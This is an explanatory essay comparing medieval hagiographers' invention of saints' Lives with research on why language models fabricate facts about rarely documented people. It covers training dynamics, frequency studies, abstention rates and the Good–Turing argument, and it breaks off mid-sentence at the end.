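# Why language models fabricate about sparsely documented historical figures and saints

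## What is fabrication, and what kind of record do saints and minor figures leave?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes state invented details as fact. Researchers usually call this hallucination, though some prefer confabulation or fabrication. Minor historical figures are an obvious place to look for it, since a model has had little text about them to learn from. Saints are a more peculiar case because there is very little reliable evidence about many of them, but medieval authors still wrote them long Lives. These belong to hagiography, the literature about the lives, deaths and miracles of saints, and resemble one another so closely that a newly invented episode can pass for a traditional one.

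Human authors faced the same gaps. Agnellus, a priest of Ravenna in northern Italy, wrote a history of the city's bishops that covers nearly eight hundred years. It dates from between 830 and 846, according to *E05782* (frances, 2018), an entry in an Oxford University database. Agnellus questioned old inhabitants, read tombstones and inscriptions, searched ruins and studied the portraits of bishops on church walls, according to *Agnellus of Ravenna* (Dale, 1920). He found very little about most of the first dozen bishops. In chapter 32, in his entry on the fifth-century bishop Exuperantius, he explains how he filled the gaps when he found nothing.

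The blog post *A hagiographer confesses* quotes the passage in Charles W. Jones's English version, from a book on St Nicholas. In that version, Agnellus says he "invented a Life" where he could find no story, to avoid leaving a blank in the list. The post also prints the milder Latin, *illorum vitam composui*, "I composed their life". Agnellus uses the same verb a few lines earlier for the whole book, and there Jones translates it as "put together". Agnellus therefore did not choose a word for making things up, but what he describes is hard to call anything else, since he composed these Lives for bishops about whom he had learned nothing from old people, buildings or any authority.

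Agnellus also gives a reason for thinking that he had not lied. The bishops, he writes, were preachers, chaste men, givers of alms and winners of souls for God. He was inferring their deeds from what bishops in general were like. Jones's English translation reads as if portraits had taught him the content of the Lives, but in the Latin he appeals to portraits only for the bishops' appearance.

### How a language model stores and states facts

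A language model can produce the same sort of text in a quite different way. The model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model processes an enormous collection of text and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). The training procedure then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Facts get into the parameters as a by-product of this process, without anyone entering them one at a time. For example, if the text contains "Procopius died at Caesarea", raising the probability of "Caesarea" after "Procopius died at" lowers the loss.

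Pretraining produces a base model that continues text, and post-training turns it into an assistant that answers questions. Unless somebody supplies a document or a search tool, the assistant answers from its parameters alone.

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied how a model stores facts in its parameters during training, under controlled conditions. They invented people, each with a unique name and six attributes: date of birth, birthplace, university, field of study, employer and current location. A program wrote their biographies by inserting these attributes into stock sentences. No attribute followed from any other, so a model could predict a person's birthplace only if it had stored that fact. They trained a small model, with eight layers and 44 million parameters, on these biographies and measured its loss on the attribute words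 alone.

Learning went through three phases. The model quickly picked up the general statistics, such as which birthplaces occur and how often. Its performance then stalled at the level of an ideal predictor that has no information about any individual. The average loss of such a predictor is the entropy of the attribute, *H* = −Σ *p*(*a*) log *p*(*a*), summed over the possible values *a*. For a birthday equally likely to fall on any of 365 days, the predictor does best by giving each day a probability of 1/365, and *H* is log 365. The model started to attach particular attributes to particular names only after this plateau, whose length grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the population.

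During the plateau, the model was forming its recall mechanism, which Zucchet and colleagues describe based on their own tests and earlier research on larger models. An early attention layer (a part of the network that moves information between positions in the text) combines the pieces of a name into one representation at the name's last token. Feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, respond to that representation much as a lookup table responds to a key. A late attention layer then selects the attribute that the sentence calls for.

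A model that can recall an attribute from a name, such as a saint's town, may be unable to recall the name from the attribute. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reviews experiments in which further training on "A is B" did not teach a model "B is A".

Language models also learn facts gradually. *Facts in Stats* (2025) summarises a study in which researchers added fictional facts to pretraining data and tracked the probabilities the model gave them. Each exposure raised a fact's probability a little, and the gain faded unless the fact appeared again. In other experiments the paper reviews, a model could answer questions about a fact only if its training data had stated the fact in several different wordings. Both results give reason to expect trouble with names that seldom occur, though how much trouble needs to be measured.

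A lookup table can return "no entry" for a new name. Next-token prediction does not guarantee an equivalent, because the model must always spread its probability over some continuation. In the synthetic biographies, models began making overconfident predictions about people they had never encountered as soon as they began to learn individuals. During the earlier plateau, they had followed the population's statistics, which is the right policy for an unfamiliar person. These were small models trained on artificial data, without post-training, so the results do not show how often a commercial assistant will invent a martyr's father. They do show that a model can produce a definite answer without any stored fact behind it.

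### What counts as fabrication

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

A fabrication is a specific claim that a model states as fact but no source supports. Kalai and colleagues define hallucinations slightly differently, as plausible falsehoods, and mention a common alternative, output that is "not grounded in the training data". Their mathematics works with either definition because it assumes that the training text has no errors, but the choice matters a great deal for saints. Respected texts about saints contain many falsehoods, and many other claims can't be checked. For example, nobody can prove that the father of some early bishop of Ravenna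 was not a baker. A definition based on sources still works in these cases. Oddly, it also allows a fabricated claim to be true if it happens to match something nobody recorded, as Agnellus's claim that his bishops gave alms probably does.

Some researchers use the word more narrowly. *HAD* (2025), a system for detecting hallucinations, sorts factual failures into contradictions, which established knowledge refutes, and fabrications, which nobody can verify. Its fabrications include "fictional attribution", meaning invented claims about real people and things. Under this scheme, the false birthdays would be contradictions and the baker would be a fabrication. The distinction makes sense for a detector, but the wider sense of the word is better for comparing famous people with obscure ones, because under the narrower one the same kind of guess would change category depending on how much historians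 know.

Fabrication differs from plain error, though the line between them is not always clear. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", the same model answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. Kalai and colleagues count this as a hallucination too, one that contradicts the user's prompt, but the model was miscounting letters that the prompt contained. Mixing up two towns of the same name is likewise an error about material that exists. Mixing up two saints is harder to classify. If a model gives one martyr another's parents, no source supports the resulting claim about the first martyr, and a reader cannot tell from the answer alone whether the model confused two people or invented the detail. Under the definition above, the claim counts as fabrication whatever the cause.

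A model may also repeat a source that is wrong. *Hallucination to Truth* (2025), a review of research on factuality, notes that models absorb inaccurate and fictional statements in training and have no explicit mechanism for telling them from true ones. Agnellus made a similar mistake when he defended his use of portraits by quoting a description of St Paul's features as the work of St Ambrose, bishop of Milan. The modern editor of the Latin points out that the quoted text only circulates under Ambrose's name, so Agnellus was repeating a false attribution that his source already carried.

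Abstention means declining to give a substantive answer, for instance by replying "I don't know". A model can also abstain partially by giving a vaguer answer. Kalai and colleagues contrast "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn" as answers from someone unsure of a date, and the second leaves much less room for fabrication. A model that always abstains never fabricates but is useless, so a count of fabrications means little unless we also know how often the model abstained.

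### What survives of a minor saint

*The Legends of the Saints* (Delehaye, 1907) is the classic account of how saints acquired their stories. Hippolyte Delehaye was a Jesuit and a Bollandist, a member of a society of scholars who edit and critically examine saints' Lives. The hagiographer he describes typically starts with a name, a shrine and perhaps a rank, such as martyr or bishop. He writes because pilgrims want to hear about the saint and his superiors have ordered a text. Delehaye calls a large class of these Lives historical romances, and concludes that in many cases a historian can safely infer from them only the saint's name, the existence of the shrine and the date of the feast.

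Hagiographers made up for the shortage of information in two ways. The simpler was to write down what probably happened. For a martyr, there was already a standard outline. A persecution breaks out, and soldiers arrest the hero, who confesses his faith before a judge, endures terrible tortures and dies. Miracles follow at his tomb. By convention, the judge is a monster and the martyr's speeches resemble sermons. Writers could prolong the torture as much as they liked, since Providence kept the victim alive. In the Passion of St Clement of Ancyra, it lasts twenty-eight years.

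Lives of other saints began with prophecies before birth, went on to virtues and miracles, and ended with cures after death. In these accounts, a bishop had to resist his own consecration, because accepting readily would seem to show a lack of humility. A monk had to fast and keep vigils, and Delehaye remarks that an author could say so "without risk of blundering".

A template is a sequence of typical claims, like this one, that many texts of one kind share and that can be applied to anyone. Agnellus reasoned from a template when he credited his bishops with chastity and almsgiving. Writers can apply one even when they have very little information, as they did with St Expeditus. An early martyrology, a calendar of martyrs, lists him in April under Melitene in Armenia. Later writers, some of them in Delehaye's own day, turned that entry into a story about a valiant commander of a Roman legion.

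The other way was to borrow from other saints' Lives. Delehaye's most thorough example is the Life of St Vincent Madelgarus, whose sources a fellow Bollandist, Albert Poncelet, had traced. The author copied the opening of his preface from the Life of St Erminus and a second introduction, word for word, from Gregory of Tours on St Patroclus. Vincent's early years also draw on the Life of St Erminus. His marriage comes from Gregory's Life of Leobardus, and his son's entry into the clergy from Gregory on St Gallus. He prays and does penance in the words of the Life of St Bavo and prepares for death in those of the Life of St Ursmar. A blind cleric recovers his sight at Vincent's tomb, as one does in Gregory's stories about St Martin. The author had one historical source, the Life of Vincent's relative St Waldetrudis, and copied six chapters from it.

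Some authors took an existing saint's legend and changed the name. St Martina's passion is identical to St Tatiana's, and St Ephysius of Cagliari, in Sardinia, received the legend of a Palestinian martyr with a few places altered. Delehaye did not call most of these writers forgers, reserving that word for those who set out to deceive. The definition of fabrication given above does not depend on intention, so it can also be applied to text written by a computer program.

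Delehaye cautions that a detail can look stock and still be true, which matters to anyone who grades such material. John Colombini and Ignatius of Loyola both founded religious orders and died in Italy on 31 July. Both had turned to religion after reading saints' Lives, and popes named Clement later suppressed both orders. A critic who found these details in two medieval manuscripts would conclude that one author had copied the other, but both sets of facts are historical. A claim's resemblance to a pattern is a reason to look for a source, but it does not prove the claim false.

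A minor secular figure may leave just as little information, but of a different kind. Agnellus names a banker, Julian, who founded the church of San Vitale in Ravenna with Bishop Ecclesius and spent 26,000 solidi (gold coins) on it. The relevant chapter appears in *E05811*, another entry in the Oxford database (Bryan 2018). Ecclesius held office from 522 to 532, so the record gives Julian's name and occupation, a building, an approximate date and a sum of money. A witness to a single charter leaves less, often only a name, a place and a date, while a list of office-holders adds a title and a term of office. Charters follow a formula that covers the transaction and omits the witness's childhood and death, and no genre of edifying Lives of bankers developed to supply such details.

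Records of church office-holders and of secular people can also follow a pattern. Agnellus modelled his book on the Roman *Liber Pontificalis*, the "Book of Popes", which McKitterick, in *Being Pagan, Being Christian in Late Antiquity and Early Middle Ages*, describes as a series of formulaic biographies from St Peter to the end of the ninth century. In modern reference works, birthplace, university and employer follow one another so predictably that Zucchet and colleagues could build an artificial population from these details. Julian's record has less of a pattern than a martyr's, but a reader or a model could still guess that he had a birthplace and a family.

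### Three standards for a claim about a saint

Anyone who checks a model's statements about a saint must first decide what to check them against. A claim can fall into at least three categories. It may be historically attested, meaning that evidence close to the events supports it. It may be legendary, meaning that a traditional text contains it but historians have no good reason to believe it. Or it may appear in no source. St Procopius, who was martyred in the emperor Diocletian's persecution, is a good test case because Delehaye could compare a contemporary account of him with the legends that replaced it.

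The first claim, that Procopius was a church reader at Scythopolis and died by the sword at Caesarea in Palestine, is attested. Eusebius, bishop of Caesarea and an eyewitness of the persecution, wrote a short account of the martyrdom. In it, Procopius reads in church, interprets into Syriac and casts out evil spirits. Brought before the judge Flavian, he refuses to sacrifice and quotes a line of Homer about having one king rather than many. Flavian takes this as an insult to the emperors, who then ruled jointly, and has him beheaded.

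A model that states that Procopius was an army officer called Neanias until a vision of a cross converted him is repeating a legend, so it has not fabricated anything. In the legend, Diocletian makes Neanias, a young pagan, duke of Alexandria and sends him to punish Christians. On the road there is an earthquake, and a crystal cross appears. Christ later baptises Neanias in prison and renames him Procopius. Delehaye recognised the conversion of St Paul and the vision of Constantine among the story's borrowed parts. The story was still old and respectable enough for churchmen to cite it in defence of sacred images at the second Council of Nicaea, in the eighth century. The model makes a mistake if it presents the story as history, but not if it writes "according to his legend, Procopius was a soldier".

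A model would be fabricating if it stated as fact that Procopius's younger brother, a physician, carried the saint's body to Tyre for burial. This claim, invented here as an example, is found nowhere. Neither Eusebius nor any of the three legends that Delehaye summarises mentions a brother. In the earliest legend, unnamed Christians take the body away and bury it. A brother would fit into that scene, so a reader who knew the genre but not the text would have little reason to be suspicious.

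Of the three verdicts, "found nowhere" takes the most work to establish, because it requires searching every text where the claim might appear. Delehaye reported that most versions of the Procopius legend were still unpublished when he wrote. In practice, a grader can show only that a claim is missing from a stated set of texts. The choice of texts also affects a model's score. The same faithful retelling of the soldier legend will score badly if graders accept only what historians accept, and well if they accept any traditional text.

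For many saints, almost nothing is attested. Delehaye observed that if only the legends of Procopius had survived, historians would be left with nothing but unanswered questions about him. They are in roughly that position with several other warrior saints, whose only literary sources are legends of the same kind.

### Thin and patterned records

The record of an obscure saint is both thin and patterned, two properties that are easy to confuse. A thin record contains few independent statements about a person, however many copies survive, because copies add no evidence. The passion of the Scillitan martyrs, an early group of African Christians, survives in seven versions, but these are not seven independent witnesses. The most widely copied of the three legends of Procopius is also the latest, and its author mainly added rhetoric and misplaced learning.

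A figure can be mentioned often and still be poorly documented. St Barbara and St Catherine are famous, but Delehaye doubted that anyone would ever find decisive evidence about who they were. A model's training text may contain thousands of passages about such a saint, nearly all derived from one legend, so the model could learn the legend but would have almost no opportunity to learn any history. Entity frequency, the number of times the training text mentions a person or thing, is therefore an imperfect guide to how much anyone knows about them.

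A patterned record is one whose claims follow a template. Human writers, at least, have produced such records whether or not evidence was scarce. St Bernard of Clairvaux had companions who wrote down what they saw. One of them, Alexander of Cologne, was standing near an archer who had mocked Bernard and then fell senseless; Bernard prayed and helped the man to his feet. Despite this eyewitness evidence, three authors a century later wrote that the archer had died and Bernard had raised him to life, a standard miracle. The same thing had happened earlier to the record of Procopius. The writer of his earliest legend had Eusebius's account to work from, but produced a text seven or eight times as long, with stock tortures, a stock vision and a stock monstrous judge. Delehaye points out that this writer could not plead lack of information.

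Testing whether either property makes a language model more likely to fabricate requires experiments that vary the two separately. The table gives one historical figure for each combination. The right-hand column is labeled "weakly patterned" rather than "unpatterned" because pattern is a matter of degree.

| | Strongly patterned | Weakly patterned |
|---|---|---|
| **Thin record** | St Ephysius of Cagliari, whose story is the Procopius legend with the names changed | Julian the banker, known for founding a church and paying for it |
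| **Ample record** | St Bernard of Clairvaux, with eyewitness accounts and a large stock of conventional miracles | Cicero, whose own letters and speeches survive in bulk |

Comparing Ephysius with Cicero would change both the quantity of evidence and the pattern, so a difference in the number of fabrications could come from either. Comparing Ephysius with Julian changes mainly the pattern, and comparing him with Bernard changes mainly the quantity of evidence. These pairs are still imperfect, because the training text may mention one figure far more often than the other.

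## Do models make more errors about things they have seldom read about?

Language models answer less accurately about things that seldom appear in their training text. Researchers have found this with trivia questions, paragraph-long descriptions and scholarly references, and it was still true of large models tested in 2026. It is harder to say whether models also fabricate more about rare things, because accuracy falls too when a model declines to answer more often.

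### Counting what a model has read

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents relevant to each question in two standard quizzes. They treated a document as relevant if it mentioned both the subject of the question and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten relevant documents, and over 55% when there were around 10,000.

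Kandpal and colleagues tested whether questions about rare things are simply harder by measuring how accurately people answered one of the quizzes with the background text in front of them. People were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, where the models were least accurate. This rules out badly worded questions as the explanation, though reading an answer off a page is a different task from remembering it.

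They also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters, deleted every document relevant to a sample of questions (about 30% of the training text), and trained a second model on the rest. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents but barely changed on those with few, because the first model had already done badly on them. So the first model did learn answers from the relevant documents, but a handful of documents usually wasn't enough.

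Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) varied frequency more directly in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*. They trained small models to say which of two countries is larger. Early in training, the models tended to pick whichever country they had read about more often. Evening out the number of mentions weakened this tendency, and the models learned the correct comparison sooner. With natural frequencies, some of the bias lasted until late in training. A similar bias might lead a model to answer a question about an obscure saint with facts about a famous one, but Chan and colleagues did not test that.

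Counting how often a subject appears in a training collection takes a lot of computing, and outsiders can't do it when a company keeps the collection private. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) therefore uses monthly Wikipedia page views as a stand-in. Its 14,000 questions, known as PopQA, cover 16 kinds of fact, such as a person's occupation or a film's director. The correlation between the logarithm of page views and a correct answer was about 0.1 for one of the smallest models and 0.4 for the largest version of GPT-3. Larger models did better mainly on questions about popular subjects. On the 4,000 least popular questions, models of very different sizes all scored between 15% and 19%.

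### Lower accuracy and more fabrication

Unlike the results above, *Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) separates wrong answers from refusals. The researchers sorted people, films, books and other entities by popularity and cut each list into three groups, each with a third of the total popularity. The most popular group, the head, is tiny. The least popular, the tail, contains over 99.9% of the film titles. The researchers put about 18,000 questions to 16 models and told them to answer "unsure" when they were not confident.

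Accuracy fell from head to tail for every model, but the rate of wrong answers did not always rise. The table shows two models, with the last two columns calculated from the published rates.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4, head** | 40.3% | 23.3% | 36.4% | 37% |
| **GPT-4, tail** | 19.0% | 15.9% | 65.1% | 46% |
| **Llama 2-70B, head** | 16.2% | 30.3% | 53.5% | 65% |
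| **Llama 2-70B, tail** | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% | 86% |

GPT-4 gave fewer wrong answers about obscure entities than about famous ones because it declined to answer far more often. Llama 2 declined at nearly the same rate however well known the entity was, so its wrong answers increased as its accuracy fell. When they did answer, both models were less reliable about obscure entities, which is the risk for someone reading an answer about a minor bishop. Sun and colleagues suspect that differences in post-training explain the contrast. Instructions also matter. In a hand-checked sample, removing the "unsure" option raised ChatGPT's rate of wrong answers by 13 percentage points.

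In *WildHallucinations*, Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2024) asked 15 models to write a paragraph about each of 7,919 names taken from real chatbot conversations. About half the names had no Wikipedia page. A program split the paragraphs into individual claims and checked them against web pages. Models without web search did much worse on rarer names, but the score used for this comparison gives zero both to refusals and to paragraphs with any unsupported claim, so the drop mixes fabrication with refusals.

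People were one of the hardest categories. Web pages supported 80% of GPT-3.5's claims about people and 92% of its claims about places. Claude 3 Haiku's claims were the best supported overall, but it gave answers for only 73% of the names. GPT-4o's claims were the best supported on the names that all five leading models answered.

### A formula for recall

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined model size and topic frequency in a single formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ran from broad to narrow, such as "Health", "Infectious disease", "Malaria prevention" and "Insecticide-treated bed nets for malaria". They estimated how much the training text covered each topic by counting the works about it in OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarship. The counts ranged from 8.6 million for "Energy" to 32 for "School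 dropout prevention in rural areas".

The models produced 8,913 references. An automatic checker called SourceVerify looked for each one and compared its title, authors, year, venue and identifier with real records. Matching details raised the reference's authenticity score and contradictory ones lowered it. Another language model judged whether the work was relevant to the topic. The final quality score, between 0 and 1, was authenticity multiplied by relevance. The checker agreed with human reviewers on 94.4% of ratings and never passed a reference they had judged fake. Smith co-founded the checking service, so the team left Smith's ratings out of these figures.

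For the main analysis they used 16 models of known size, from 1 to 405 billion parameters. The best-fitting formula was

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 log₁₀ *S* − 5.19)

where *P* is the number of parameters in billions, *S* is the number of works on the topic, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The formula explains 60% of the variance in quality. Model size alone accounts for 42% and topic frequency adds another 18%.

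The abstract reports that the share rises to 74–94% within single families of models, such as Llama or Gemma. That range deserves less weight than the 60%. The body of the paper shows that it comes from fits of quality against model size, with three to six models per family, and a line through three points often fits well.

Smith and colleagues explain the formula in terms of signal and noise. A model has to store more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so their representations overlap, which researchers call superposition. When the model retrieves one concept, the others interfere. Suppose a concept's signal has strength *f*^*b*, where *f* is how often the concept occurred in training, and the typical interference is 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of dimensions available for facts. The model recalls the concept if the signal is stronger than the interference. The ratio of the two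 is *f*^*b* × √*N*, and its logarithm is *b* log *f* + ½ log *N*. If *N* grows as a power of model size and *f* grows as a power of the number of works on the topic, the effects of log *P* and log *S* add together, as they do in the formula.

This requires assuming three power laws, which cannot be tested separately with these data because the fit shows only their combined effect. The researchers also chose an S-shaped curve, partly because it keeps the score between 0 and 1. A topic with more published works has more facts to learn as well as more repetition of each fact, and *S* combines the two. The data fit the signal-to-noise account, but they would probably fit other accounts too.

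The paper also gives straight-line slopes. Quality rises by about 0.224 for each tenfold increase in model size, as measured in the Llama family, and by 0.08 for each tenfold increase in topic frequency. If a model scores 0.60 on a topic with 100,000 published works, its expected score on a topic with 100 works is 0.36, because the second topic is three tenfold steps rarer and 3 × 0.08 = 0.24. Making up that loss with size alone would take a model about twelve times as large, since 0.24 ÷ 0.224 ≈ 1.07 tenfold steps.

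The straight line is an approximation. On the full curve, the same model's accuracy would fall from 0.60 to 0.27. A model that started at 0.90 would fall to 0.69, and one that started at 0.10 would fall to 0.03.

The weakest models repeated the same names and titles, much as a saint's Life reuses stock parts. Across 236 references, Qwen3 8B used only 62 different surnames for the first author, and "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics. Llama 3.2 1B gave nine references for political science, and eight were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Larger models more often named a real paper and got some of its details wrong. The papers they recalled correctly were also more obscure, with a median of 806 citations for the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, against 2,419 for the 8B version.

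The pattern is less clear for the best models. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, but across all 24 topics its scores had almost no correlation with topic frequency (0.02, against a median of 0.55 for the 38 models). Smith and colleagues attribute this to a ceiling effect, since the model got nearly everything right. The low score on rural dropout may also not reflect fabrication alone, because there were only 32 works to find and a real paper on a neighbouring topic loses marks for relevance.

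These data are all references, which have fixed parts that a program can check, and biographies may behave differently. The models could also choose which papers to list, and presumably chose the ones they recalled best, whereas someone asking about a saint chooses the saint. However, the prompt required ten references and forbade commentary, which left little room for abstention, while a model writing a biography can omit a date of birth. The study is also observational, so the formula describes how quality varies with topic frequency but doesn't prove that frequency is the cause.

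### A medical counter-example

In one recent study, rarity made almost no difference to how often models invented medical codes. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could match phrases from hospital discharge summaries to codes from SNOMED CT, a standard vocabulary of medical concepts. Between 14% and 19% of the codes they gave did not exist. The correlation between how common a concept was and how often the models invented a code for it was −0.04, a tiny tendency to invent more codes for rarer concepts.

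The way frequency was measured probably explains much of this. Born and colleagues counted how often each concept occurred in 100,000 discharge summaries, not how often a model had read the concept next to its code. Doctors commonly write "MCV" or "RDW" for routine blood measurements without adding a SNOMED number, and these abbreviations were among the phrases with the most invented codes. Kandpal and colleagues had similarly found that when a question's subject and its answer seldom appeared together, how often either one appeared no longer predicted accuracy.

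The task also differs from recalling a saint's life. A SNOMED code is a long number whose last digit is calculated from the others, so getting one digit wrong usually produces a code that cannot exist. A slightly wrong memory of a saint would more likely produce another believable story. Only nonexistent codes counted as hallucinations in the study. Opus 4.6 gave the correct code for 45% of phrases and a nonexistent one for 14%, which leaves about 41% where it gave a real code for the wrong concept. Rarity may have affected those errors, but the correlation does not include them.

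Another of their results does fit the usual pattern of more errors about rarer things. The models invented codes slightly more often for more specific concepts (a correlation of 0.09), and Born and colleagues suggest that training text contains the general codes more often. The study is a good reason not to treat any count of mentions as a measure of what a model has learned, but it is weak evidence that frequency has no effect on biographies.

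*MemoReason* (2026) reports another weak result, from a reading task. It replaced the real names in documents with invented ones and measured how much worse a model then answered questions about the documents. The drop in performance had no clear relation to how often the real names occurred in the training text (correlation −0.10, with a confidence interval that includes zero). But the documents supplied the facts, so the answers depended much less on what the model had learned about the names.

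### What makes something rare?

Page views measure how many people look something up now, so they are a poor measure of how much text about it existed when a company trained its model. Many people may view St Catherine's Wikipedia page, but the training text can still mention a particular detail of her legend only once or twice. For a claim about such a detail, the number of passages that mention both Catherine and the detail would be a better guide than her fame.

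WildHallucinations estimates rarity from the probability that a small language model assigns to the name. This could be badly misleading for saints, because a saint with a large cult may have an unusual name and an obscure martyr may be called John.

Counting mentions directly is also difficult, because one person can have several names. A program looking for Procopius has to recognise Neanias as the same man and keep him apart from every other Procopius. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) counts each form of a name separately from the total for the entity. It leaves out cases with a count of zero, since the program may simply have failed to link a name to its owner. Kandpal and colleagues discarded questions with no relevant documents for the same reason. These exclusions are sensible, but they remove the rarest cases, which would include many minor saints.

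Questions about rare and common things may still differ in difficulty. *CommonWhy* (2026) controls for this by building both kinds of question from the same patterns of reasoning, and every model it tested did worse on the rare entities. Some questions are also easy to guess. In PopQA, models often named the right country for obscure subjects, apparently from clues in the names, and their accuracy on these questions did not depend on popularity. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) avoids guessable questions by using facts that are hard to infer, such as the exact year of a founding.

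Guessing greatly affects test results for saints, because a model can say that any medieval monk fasted and kept vigils, as hagiographers did, and probably be right. A test with many such claims will make the model look well informed about obscure monks, even though it may do very badly when asked for the name of a monk's mother.

The checking can also exaggerate the gap between famous and obscure subjects. Zhao and colleagues found that 19–26% of the claims their program had marked as unsupported were not mistakes. A checker that can find only a few pages about an obscure person is likely to reject more true claims. Rare facts may also have more than one defensible answer. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tests whether models can recall the different verified accounts of a rare fact, whereas an ordinary quiz would accept only one. If such a quiz listed Procopius as a church reader, it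 would mark "soldier" wrong.

### Does the gap persist in recent models?

Large models tested in 2026 still did worse on obscure subjects than on popular ones, though the gap was smaller. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) reports factual scores for long answers about rivers, natural disasters and cars. GPT-5 scored between 0.74 and 0.88 on the most popular subjects and between 0.50 and 0.63 on the least popular. A smaller Llama model fell from 0.39 to 0.15 on rivers and from 0.48 to 0.18 on disasters, though not on cars. As with the scholarly references, the larger model was more accurate on both popular and obscure subjects.

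When a request is open-ended, a model can also respond by stating fewer facts. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) asked models for everything they knew about each of 10,000 subjects from Wikipedia. The prompt told them to return nothing if they did not recognise the subject, and warned that there might be only five or ten facts to give about a less popular one. The researchers measured the share of a model's statements that sources supported and the share of the known facts that the model stated. A model that says little about a subject, but says it accurately, scores lower only on the second measure, while one that invents details scores lower on the first. The first score can rise while the second falls, as happened when the models had to answer in a standardised format. The test left out anyone whose Wikipedia article was shorter than 2,000 characters.

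A model can omit a fact even when the fact is stored in its parameters. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they showed it the article up to the point where the fact appears and had it complete the sentence or answer a question. They then asked about the same fact without the article, in several wordings, sometimes giving one part of the fact and asking for the other, and sometimes the reverse.

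GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts by this measure, but they could not reliably recall 25–33% of them without reasoning before they answered. The gap between popular and rare facts was only a few percentage points in storage but often more than 25 in recall. When the models reasoned first, they recalled 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. If the same holds for saints, a large model may get a simple question about a martyr wrong even though it can correctly complete the relevant sentence of the martyr's Wikipedia article.

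Results are worse for smaller models and more obscure facts. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) tested five open models, with 8 to 120 billion parameters, on 791,060 rare facts in Arabic and English. Each model failed to show knowledge of 67–93% of the facts in each language. Longer reasoning seldom helped. At least 98.8% of the reasoning text that models produced about unknown facts led to a wrong answer. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examines confident mistakes by two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. In over a third of these mistakes on PopQA questions, the first token of the right answer was missing from the model's top 100 candidates. The same was true of fewer than 8.3% of the mistakes on a quiz about better-known subjects.

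These results can be reconciled if large models have stored most of what Wikipedia contains but not the much larger body of facts beyond it. Errors about a saint with a decent article may then be failures of recall, which a more detailed question or some reasoning can help with. If a saint is recorded only in a line in a calendar of martyrs, the model may have nothing stored to recall, and more reasoning would only lead to more guessing.

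## Why would a model trained on accurate text still invent rare facts?

A base model that imitates its training text well will invent some rare facts even if every sentence in that text is true, so mistakes in the text cannot fully explain fabrication. The argument is purely statistical, so it doesn't depend on how the model works inside. It starts from a method for estimating how much a sample has missed.

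### Estimating what a sample has missed

Suppose someone collects 10,000 mentions of saints at random from a library, and 2,000 of them name a saint who appears nowhere else in the collection. The probability that the next mention names a saint who is not in the collection is about 2,000 in 10,000, or 20%. Statisticians call the probability that the next observation will be new the missing mass. The Good–Turing estimate of it, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953, is the share of observations whose value appears exactly once.

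The estimate works because the chance that the next draw is a new saint has almost the same formula as the expected share of draws whose saint appears only once. If a saint turns up with probability *p* on each draw, the chance that the saint is absent from *N* draws and then appears on the next one is *p*(1 − *p*)^*N*. The same saint contributes *p*(1 − *p*)^(*N*−1) to the expected share. Summed over all saints, the two quantities differ by at most 1/*N*, so the estimate doesn't require knowing how many saints there are or how often each one occurs.

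An unlucky sample may make the estimate inaccurate, but Kalai and colleagues restate a guarantee that limits the likely error. With 99% probability, the estimate is within about six percentage points of the truth for 10,000 observations, and within about 0.2 points for ten million.

### From missing facts to false statements

Kalai and Vempala (2023) applied this estimate to language models in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. They considered arbitrary facts, such as what a named person ate for lunch last Tuesday and where. No rule determines whether such a statement is true, so a model can learn it only by reading it. They also made conditions as favourable to accuracy as they could by assuming that the training text contains only truths, the world never changes, and no misleading prompt precedes the model's output.

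The result depends on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which they forecast a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala group all the statements to which a language model gives the same probability. The model is calibrated if that probability matches the average frequency of those statements in real text.

Suppose the missing mass is 30%, meaning that 30% of the facts in new text would be absent from the training text. A model that only repeats its training facts is miscalibrated, because it gives them 100% of its probability when they should get 70%. A calibrated model has to put at least about 30% on statements that weren't in its training text. It can't tell which of these are true, and far more of them are false, since for every lunch someone ate there are thousands of possible lunches they didn't. Nearly all of the 30% therefore goes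 to false statements.

Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound holds with at least 99% probability:

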